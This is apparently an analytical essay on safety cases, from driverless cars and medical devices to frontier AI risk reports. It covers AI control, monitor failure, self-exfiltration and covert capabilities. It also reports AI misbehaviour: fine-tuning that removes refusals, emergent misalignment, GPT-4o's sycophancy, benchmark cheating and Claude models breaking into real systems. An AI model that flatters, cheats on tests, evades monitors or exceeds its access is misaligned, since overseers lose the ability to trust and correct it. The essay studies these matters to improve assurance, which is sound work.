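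Cruise's account to regulators did as much damage as the crash. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. In 2024, the company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Any safety case that relies on monitoring also needs the company to report what the monitoring finds.

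### Recalls and drift in medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common reason. Not every recall implies a fault in the learned model, because these devices also contain a lot of ordinary software.

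Recalls are a poor way of finding gradual drift, because a single missed diagnosis doesn't show whether the system is missing more cases than before. If the eye-screening system began catching 80% of cases instead of 87%, someone would need to check its answers for about 200 people with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At the rate of disease in the original trial, specialists would have to examine about 830 people to find that many, slightly more than the trial's main analysis included.

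The share of patients who trigger an alert is much easier to monitor, because nobody has to establish the true diagnosis. In a second study of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts across 24 American hospitals rose by 43% in early 2020 while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Covid-19 had changed who was in hospital, and the University of Michigan switched the model off that April. Staff can't tell from a change in the alert rate whether the model or the patients have changed, but they can use it to decide when to check.

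### Updating a frontier model

Frontier developers release new versions every few months, and even a minor update can change a model's behavior. In peralice's experiment, mentioning a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by Fable 5.1. Someone who had tested only Fable 5.1 could have wrongly concluded that such cues would have little effect on Fable 5.2.

An update can also pass its tests and still fail within days of release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but no test measured flattery. A PCCP would probably have lacked such a test too. OpenAI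 began withdrawing the update three days after its release, which was possible because the model ran on computers the company controlled.

This ability to return to an earlier version transfers very well from other software, and so does releasing an update to a small share of users first. The FDA's condition that a device must keep its intended use doesn't transfer, because a new frontier model can usually do things its predecessor couldn't, so nearly every version would need a new submission under that condition.

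A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) works much better for a single deployment. The airline that sorts defect reports can set a limit on serious defects filed under harmless codes, test each new version on its 200,000 old reports, and switch only if the new version stays within the limit. The test takes hours rather than months. The airline also needs a contract that prevents the developer from changing the version without notice, and a plan for when the developer retires it.

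A system's behaviour can change even when the model's weights don't. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for about 16 hours. The company blamed an update to the code and instructions around the model, not the model itself. In a safety case, a "version" therefore has to include the model's weights, the developer's standing instructions, the tools, the misuse classifiers and the settings. A change to any of these should trigger the tests for the claims that depend on it.

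Customers can also change a model, because many developers let them fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples for less than 20 cents. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people, although none of the training examples mentioned anything of the kind. A developer that hosts its customers' versions can rerun its safety tests on each one and refuse to run those that fail, but tests for insecure code alone would have missed most of the problems in the GPT-4o experiment.

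### Weights that nobody can recall

Waymo could update 3,067 cars in 12 days because it owned all of them. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no list of the copies and no way to change them. It can't narrow the conditions of use, add a monitor or return the copies to an older version, and it can't observe most failures. So on the day of release, the safety case has to cover whatever people later do to the model, including with methods not yet invented.

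For a model whose weights will be published, the most useful evidence is a test of the most dangerous version that somebody could make from it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's o3 model. The comparison supports a claim about how much the release added to the danger at that time. It becomes weaker evidence as fine-tuning methods and tools improve, and the developer can't withdraw the model if the claim turns out to be false.

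### Indicators and incident reports for frontier models

Developers can also use safety performance indicators for a hosted model when they can measure the claim. Suppose the safety case claims that a misuse classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests. Each week the developer could mix 200 known dangerous requests into the classifier's traffic and treat 18 or more misses as a breach. A classifier that does catch 95% would miss that many in about 1% of weeks. If a change elsewhere in the system reduced the catch rate to 85%, the classifier would miss about 30 a week, and the developer would almost certainly detect the problem in the first week. This tests the classifier only against known kinds of request, so someone has to keep adding tricks that attackers have recently found. A lagging indicator, which counts harmful events after they happen, cannot protect against a catastrophe because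 it would register nothing until the catastrophe had happened.

Developers also need to learn from one another's failures, and laws have begun to require incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice sets the deadline for the first report at two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, allows 72 hours.

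These deadlines are as strict as those in older industries. American manufacturers of medical devices usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury. The AI laws are weaker in which incidents they cover, because most of their categories require serious harm. One exception is California's category for a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Waymo's first school-bus case involved no crash, injury or ticket, yet it was the first sign of a fault in 3,067 cars. Frontier developers sometimes publish similar near misses in their system cards, as Anthropic did when its monitoring caught a model getting around safety checks. But they choose which ones, and rarely report them in a form that lets anyone compare rates between companies.

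## Assembling the argument and having it reviewed

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders can seldom follow one from its top claim to the test results. One exception is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that stops for pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its data and the whole safety argument for its neural network in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They warn readers never to use it in a real car.

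### How SMIRK works

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars that are about to hit a pedestrian. When its radar detects an object ahead, a short program calculates the time to collision. If that is less than four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera picture. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the picture resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

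The second network is an out-of-distribution detector. It compresses the part of the picture around the pedestrian to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. Because it learned to do this on the training pictures, it rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilding error is above a threshold, SMIRK doesn't brake and leaves the driver in control.

The operational design domain (ODD) is very narrow. It covers a single-lane country road through green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

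A workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a person, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver can't counteract it.

The team generated all its data in the simulator. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 scripted scenarios, and five geometric shapes each crossed the road in 20. The training data used three of the figures and a cylinder, and the developers' own tests used two more figures. The team kept the last three figures for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the network then tested it on 208,884 pictures.

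| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(These are mostly shares of all pictures, including the roughly 4% with no pedestrian. The network alone actually found 99.9% of the pedestrians within 80 metres.)

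The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding the detector brought them well below it, but made misses within 50 metres about 18 times more common. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whom the network had found but outlined badly, so braking for them would have been right.

For the last row, the requirements set the limit at 1% of sequences, but the team compared its results with a limit of 3% and doesn't explain the difference. With the detector, SMIRK passes at 3% and fails at 1%.

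### From single pictures to sequences

Even on paper, the limit for single pictures doesn't guarantee the limit for sequences. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 7% of pictures, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance of two or more misses in five pictures is

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.042

or about 4%, which is four times the 1% limit. To meet that limit, the network would have to miss fewer than about 3.3% of single pictures.

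As with the stop-sign detector, the result also depends on whether the misses are spread out or come in runs, so engineers have to measure sequences directly.

SMIRK's misses did come in runs. The network alone missed 0.14% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If misses were independent, about one sequence in 50,000 would fail, but one in 760 did, about 70 times as often. With the detector, the network missed 2.0% of pedestrians, and sequences failed about six times as often as independence would imply.

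### The shape of the argument

Borg and colleagues built their argument with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, who created AMLAS, divide the work into six stages in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). Each stage has a template for part of the argument, which engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence. SMIRK's safety case contains 34 separate documents, data sets and other items, although it covers only a car meeting one pedestrian on an empty road.

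| Stage | Claim about SMIRK | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The network meets the safety requirements that the system's engineers gave it | Hazard workshop, description of the system and its ODD |
| Requirements | The limits on misses and false detections deal with the two hazards | Formal inspection by the partner organisations |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | The scripts that made the data, automatic checks |
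| Learning | The developers chose a suitable network and settings | Development log, the developers' own tests |
| Verification | The network meets its limits on new data | Tests by the separate company |
| Deployment | The network still meets them as part of SMIRK | 38 scenarios in the simulator, log of known errors |

The templates save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

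AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, and SMIRK's argument explicitly assumes they are correct. The 93% limit comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but didn't derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. A reviewer could not find out from the argument how many people SMIRK might fail to save.

### What a sceptical reviewer would still ask

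The most serious question concerns the road worker, whom SMIRK misses in about 9% of his pictures within 50 metres, over the 7% limit. Adding the detector caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres. The road worker accounts for 2,546 of them, although he appears in only a third of the verification pictures. The 9% estimate assumes that about 29,000 of the pictures within 50 metres show him, as they should because every figure went through the same scenarios. The overall miss rate is only 3.2% because the detector rejected few pictures of the child and hardly any of the woman.

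The likely reason is that none of the three figures in the training data wore work clothes. The team requires the data to include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The whole collection meets this requirement, but the part used for training doesn't.

SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single bad picture could stop it from braking for a road worker. It braked in all eight simulator runs that included a road worker, but eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

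A reviewer would also ask about the two pedestrian scenarios, out of 25, in which the car hit the person. SMIRK started braking in all 25, and the team counted both collisions as passes because the requirement is only that SMIRK starts to brake. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. They would have met after about a second. Half a second of braking at 6 m/s² would have reduced the car's speed by 3 m/s, so somebody should find out why it hardly changed.

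The evidence on ghost braking is thin for a different reason. SMIRK never braked for a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, but real country roads have deer and dogs, as Borg and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulator contains only what somebody has scripted, so the network has encountered very few things that are not pedestrians.

### Defeaters

Such objections are called defeaters, and safety engineers often sort them by what they challenge. The road worker is a reason to think that a claim is false, so the team would have to improve the detector or exclude road workers from the ODD. Other defeaters cast doubt on the evidence without showing that the claim is false. For example, the simulator gives every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical one, and the team accepts that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The team would need better evidence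 to resolve that doubt.

A third kind of defeater is a reason the claim might not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, SMIRK could reject every pyramid and still brake for a deer. The team would then need tests with animals or a narrower claim.

A useful safety case lists its defeaters next to the claims they threaten, with the answer to each. Some engineers count how many they have answered, so a claim with nine of ten answered looks better supported than one with three of ten. The count depends heavily on who wrote the list, since a team that thought of only two defeaters and answered both would get a perfect score. Reviewers should therefore add their own defeaters before they look at the team's answers.

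### Why confidence falls along a chain

SMIRK's top claim needs all six stages of the argument to hold. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each stage and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be 0.95⁶, or 74%, confident in the whole argument. If no two stages could fail together, the doubts add up to 30%, leaving 70% confidence. Confidence would stay at 95% only if all six doubts had the same single cause. A reviewer who doesn't know how the doubts are related can add them, because the total doubt can't exceed their sum.

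Real safety cases have many more steps. With 200 steps and 99.9% confidence in each, adding up the doubts leaves 80% confidence in the argument. This is not the probability that the system is safe, because if one step fails, the top claim loses its support but may still be true.

Engineers can regain some confidence by adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the same steps. SMIRK's team could test the brake on a track with dummies. If the reviewer has 26% doubt about the simulator argument and 20% doubt about the track argument, and these doubts are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is about 5%. But both would probably use the 93% limit, and if that limit is too low, both fail. SMIRK's existing tests have even more in common, since the team ran all of them in one simulator.

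The percentages are mostly judgements. In 2017 two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed the published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they can give implausible results. Using the arithmetic to find the weakest steps is safer than reporting its answer as a measurement. For SMIRK, a reviewer might be 99% confident in the record of how the developers trained the network and 60% confident in the simulator's resemblance to a real road. Another month of work on the training record would then do little to strengthen the argument.

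### The Nimrod review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The safety case that BAE Systems drew up for the fleet between 2001 and 2005 should have found this danger.

In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed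 the work without reading it properly.

Nancy Leveson, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 27 versions of a program, argued in 2011 that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to find some. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", which might remind writers to look for risks.

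One way to check for this bias is to ask what result would have made the team judge its system unacceptable, and whether the team wrote that down before testing. SMIRK's team had written down a limit of 1% of sequences. The result with the detector was 2.3%, yet the team still concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. Nothing in the paper suggests bad faith, and the team published everything an outsider needs to find the problem. BAE Systems' customer, by contrast, had to rely on what the company chose to present at a meeting.

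### Independent assessment

The usual protection against a biased case is a reviewer with no stake in the answer. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) from the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, suggests that regulators ask whether "competent and qualified independent auditors" have passed a driverless car's safety case. Auditors need to be independent as well as competent. Competence alone was not enough in the Nimrod review, since QinetiQ had plenty of engineers who could have found the aircraft's faults.

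Reviewers can also be more or less independent. The company that verified SMIRK's network had no part in building it, but it belonged to the same research project and used the same 3% limit. An assessor who started from the requirements document instead of the test plan would have been more likely to notice the 1% figure.

Assessors also need someone to hold responsible for each claim. SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest liability, so the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. That was a reasonable compromise for a simulator, but in a real car's safety case a named person should sign for each part, because an assessor must be able to question whoever made the judgement.

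### What the UN regulations require

The UN rules on automated driving that governments adopted in June make a reviewed safety case a condition of approval. Manufacturers will have to provide five things:

- Safety management system: the company's procedures for keeping the system safe over its whole life, which are subject to audit.
- Safety case: it must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
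- Tests: simulation, track tests and drives on real roads, with evidence that each test environment is credible.
- In-service monitoring: reports to the authorities on serious events and on how the system performs after approval.
- Data recorder: equipment in each car that stores safety-relevant data.

A case like SMIRK's would have trouble meeting the requirement for credible test environments, because its simulator has never been compared systematically with a real road.

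The rules contain few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the UN forum in March that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The authority still runs its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. Draft guidance from the spring, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lets assessors base these tests on the claims in the safety case and choose situations inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. Assessors can judge whether the manufacturer has tested enough by looking at driving conditions, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, since none is sufficient alone.

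### The case for reviewing arguments

This approach is needed because automated driving is too complex to assess with performance tests alone, according to an earlier EU regulation on fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex). The manufacturer's own evidence must also show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. One list of tests could hardly suit both a lorry on a motorway and a robotaxi in a city centre, and manufacturers could tune their systems to a published list.

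A safety case puts the burden on the company that knows most about the system. It also gives the assessor specific claims to challenge. If a manufacturer claims that its car stops for road workers, the assessor can test it on a track with a road worker in clothes the manufacturer didn't choose. In-service reporting can later reveal problems that both the manufacturer and the assessor missed, but only after the car is on the road.

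The main objection is that without a pass mark, approval depends on the assessor's judgement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, told American regulators in February that rules about a company's processes don't set a minimum level of safety, and that third-party review doesn't make the judgement less subjective. It also pointed out that nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful human driver", the standard an automated system has to match.

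The car makers have an interest here because they want to keep certifying their own vehicles, but they supported adopting the global rules, and they are right about the benchmark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which each manufacturer explains its own interpretation and no approach counts as better than another. The choice can matter a lot. About 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver, and a careful driver doesn't drive drunk. A manufacturer that used the average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark would allow itself over 40% more deaths than one that excluded those crashes and used 0.76.

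### Whether assessors can refuse

An assessor who lacks the skill to find a flaw will approve a flawed case. The Alliance warned that outside testers may not have the technical capacity to assess these systems across the full range of complex situations. The draft guidance mentions an international standard for competent test laboratories but doesn't require anyone to be accredited under it.

The regulation covers the competence only of authorities that grant approvals. Switzerland asked in January whether the provision would also cover authorities that receive them, and Britain's representative answered that it would not. This makes sense because a receiving country doesn't repeat the assessment. But it also means that if one authority is less able or less strict than the rest, a manufacturer can apply there and sell the car in every country that recognises the approval.

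Opaque components make the assessor's job harder. Under another part of the draft guidance, if the system helps to cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and show that it has dealt with it. In October, Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper lists difficulties with reproducing such a system's behaviour and with finding the root cause of an accident. A manufacturer could retrain the model and show that it no longer crashes in a replay of the collision, but the assessor would have little way of telling whether the retraining had removed the underlying cause or only prevented that particular collision.

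Skilled assessors may still find it hard to reject a safety case. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. An assessor paid by the manufacturer has a reason to keep the client. A government that wants driverless cars on its roads may press its own authority to approve them, and a refusal late in development could cost a company billions. An authority can reduce this pressure by reviewing the safety case in stages, starting with the acceptance criterion and the ODD, while changes are still cheap.

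Authorities have started to compare their approaches. A new UN workshop on implementing the rules first met on 15 October, and the vehicle standards forum received a guidance document in November. The United States is taking comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

Some of the most useful checks need no special expertise in neural networks. A reviewer who has the results for each figure separately can find by simple division that SMIRK misses the road worker too often. An authority that receives only a summary would see the 3.2% but not those separate results. Car makers usually treat such detailed data as confidential, and the Alliance lists the risk to confidential business information among its concerns about the global rules.

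## Judging frontier developers' safety cases by these standards

Developers do not need regulatory approval to release a frontier model in Europe or the United States. They still publish long documents arguing that their models are safe enough, and researchers have sketched what a full safety case for such a model might contain.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

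- Inability: the robber is an infant. The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if somebody published its weights and removed every restriction.
- Control: the robber is in jail. The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because of the monitors and restrictions around it.
- Trustworthiness: the robber doesn't steal. The model could do great harm, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
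- Deference: the head of the security firm says the diamond is safe. Another AI system, which people already have good reason to trust, vouches for the model.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. They rate sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how capable a model they could cover. None gets full marks on all three. Tests for dangerous abilities score well on the first two and badly on the third, because a model that could do half the mental work in a large economy would probably have some of those abilities.

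Their example of an acceptance criterion is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period that the safety case covers. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months, and each model has its own window with a 0.1% risk. Over ten years, or 60 windows, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6%. With five such developers, it is about 26%. A limit on each model's risk therefore doesn't limit the public's total risk unless somebody also accounts for the number of models.

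### Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

The most detailed template for an inability argument is about hacking. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) comes from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

They first separate familiar kinds of attack from new ones. For the familiar kinds, they describe scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. They then test whether the model can help with the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their main scenario, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find or exploit a flaw in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the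 level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

| Claim | Evidence | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios include the easiest serious attacks | Outside experts' analysis of threats | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The test tasks predict success in those scenarios | Experiments with people of known skill, expert judgement | Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly |
| The model's results stay below the apprentice's level | Scores, independent review of the results | A total score may hide how skills combine in a real attack |
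| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Good tools and prompts, further training on worked examples | A hostile state may have better examples to train on |

The tasks are puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts with a search engine solve four of 40 puzzles and apprentices solve 14, or 35%. Non-experts who also have the model solve seven, or 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 32%. The claim holds narrowly, because the top of that interval is just below the apprentices' 35%.

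If somebody then doubles the score by writing software around the model, the claim is false. Clymer and colleagues use "margin of safety" to mean the distance between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. The developer has to argue that better tools and prompts will not close this margin during the deployment window, or else watch for such improvements and be able to withdraw the model.

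Nobody can write test tasks for attacks that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary. They list two defeaters: harm could happen faster than the monitoring can detect it, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its product. If the developer has published the weights, it can't take the model offline at all.

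*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early cases would rely on models' inability to cause serious harm, and that models would eventually become too capable for this argument to hold. In hacking, this took about two years. When OpenAI wrote in August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, it was in effect saying that it could not make the inability argument.

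The same thing is happening with AI research, another ability for which developers set thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The company wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so needed more subjective judgements than it would like. By August its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A saturated test, on which a model gets nearly everything right, can no longer measure the margin of safety.

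### What Anthropic argues instead

Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports, which come closer to a safety case than system cards do. Anthropic explained in the first, from February, that it concentrates on a few catastrophic risks. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. It deals with misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

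The section on misalignment has the clearest structure. It covers the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering safety research results. Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm, including hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data and a model copying its own weights to outside computers. It then makes eight numbered claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through them one at a time.

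Anthropic divides the risk by kind of misalignment. For each kind, it considers, roughly, how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely Anthropic is to fail to stop that harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance of failing to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
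| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with likelihood | Low |

The "very low" in the second row rests on four kinds of evidence. Earlier models with similar training showed no such misalignment. Models that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave everywhere did so in obvious ways. The company thinks it unlikely that a model would behave well throughout training and badly afterwards. Finally, its tests of the finished models included many situations in which misalignment could have appeared.

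Most of this evidence is that Anthropic looked for something and did not find it, which counts only if the company would have found it if it were there. Anthropic uses Claim 1 to argue that it would have. The claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that if Claim 1 is true, severe misalignment has a 2% chance of existing, a 50% chance of then leading to a catastrophic attempt, and a 20% chance of that attempt getting past the safeguards. The risk is 0.2%. If Claim 1 is false, the clean record is much weaker evidence and the safeguards work badly, so the chance that severe misalignment exists might be 20% and the chance of getting past the safeguards 90%. The risk is then 9%. An assessor who gives Claim 1 a 90% chance of being true should put the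 overall risk at about 1.1%, with more than four-fifths of it coming from the 10% chance that the claim is false.

So Claim 1 deserves most of an assessor's time. To its credit, Anthropic begins its list of limitations with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also lists evaluation awareness, which would weaken the same evidence.

### The report against the earlier steps

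A safety engineer would look first for the acceptance criterion. Anthropic gives its ratings in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between February and August. Aviation also uses words, such as "hazardous" and "major", but attaches a failure rate to each. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether "low" means one in 100 or one in 10,000, or whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold. Goemans and colleagues defend using words, arguing that a number would imply precision the evidence doesn't have. That is a fair reason to avoid a single figure, but Anthropic could still give a range.

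The conditions of use are fairly well defined, because much of the misalignment argument is about Anthropic's own use of two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The company knows who its staff are, which tools the models can use and which systems it monitors. This is much closer to the airline that sorts defect reports than to a public chatbot. The argument is weaker for outside users. Anthropic expects them to give its models less work, and less ambitious work, than its own staff do.

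Even a company's own conditions of use can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly sealed test environment to the internet.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview in April, gives more evidence about training than the usual tests of finished models would. It has sections on checking the tasks used in training, monitoring the training data, and red-teaming that monitoring. It also covers the risk that training had taught the model to do well on the safety tests. These sections correspond roughly to the data and learning stages of AMLAS. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models are weaker evidence, as tests on planted flaws usually are, and the LessWrong post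 also describes this part of the argument as weak.

Anthropic's argument about monitoring is that a model that wanted to do serious harm would probably have to try many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, and it would notice at least one and step in. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, 80% of them on monitored systems, and the monitor catches 30% of those. The chance of catching at least one is 99.6%. If the model needs only one attempt, the chance is 24%. And if the monitor misses one attempt for a reason that applies to all of them, making 20 attempts does not raise the chance of detection. Anthropic limits its argument about monitoring to harm that it can reverse, and deals separately with models that escape or run unnoticed inside its systems.

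The report also discloses a gap in monitoring. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is about 400,000 conversations a day. Good test results for the classifiers could not have revealed the gap, but mixing a few known dangerous requests into the contractors' traffic each week would have revealed it almost at once. A separate evaluation of coverage, like Google's for Gemini 4 Argon, could also have found it.

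Anthropic disclosed a lot of unflattering information that it did not have to share. The blogger thezvi, who was at first sceptical of these reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this moderately improved his opinion of the company.

Change control is harder to defend. A medical device manufacturer agrees on its test with the FDA before it retrains the model, whereas Anthropic can change both the model and the threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version in under five months. During that time the company reworded its threshold for AI research and revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons. The changes may well be improvements, and Anthropic publishes them with its reasons. But to tell whether a model has moved closer to a threshold, a reader first has to work out how much the threshold has changed.

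### Who has checked the argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their text, but it removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

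METR had much more access for its review of automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Independent assessors are useful for findings like this, which an outsider with only the public report could hardly have reached with much confidence.

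Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Anthropic wanted to withhold details that might help other AI developers move faster. That is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, much as airline passengers trust an aviation authority. Unlike an aviation authority, which has legal powers to demand documents, METR works under an agreement with the company it is assessing.

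Outside evaluators' access is improving. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such work, and in January it placed the best existing practice at the lowest level. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

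They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. METR's two reviews show why, since they came out 97 and 113 days after the date the report covers, and by then Anthropic had released another model, Opus 5.

### Arguing after the fact

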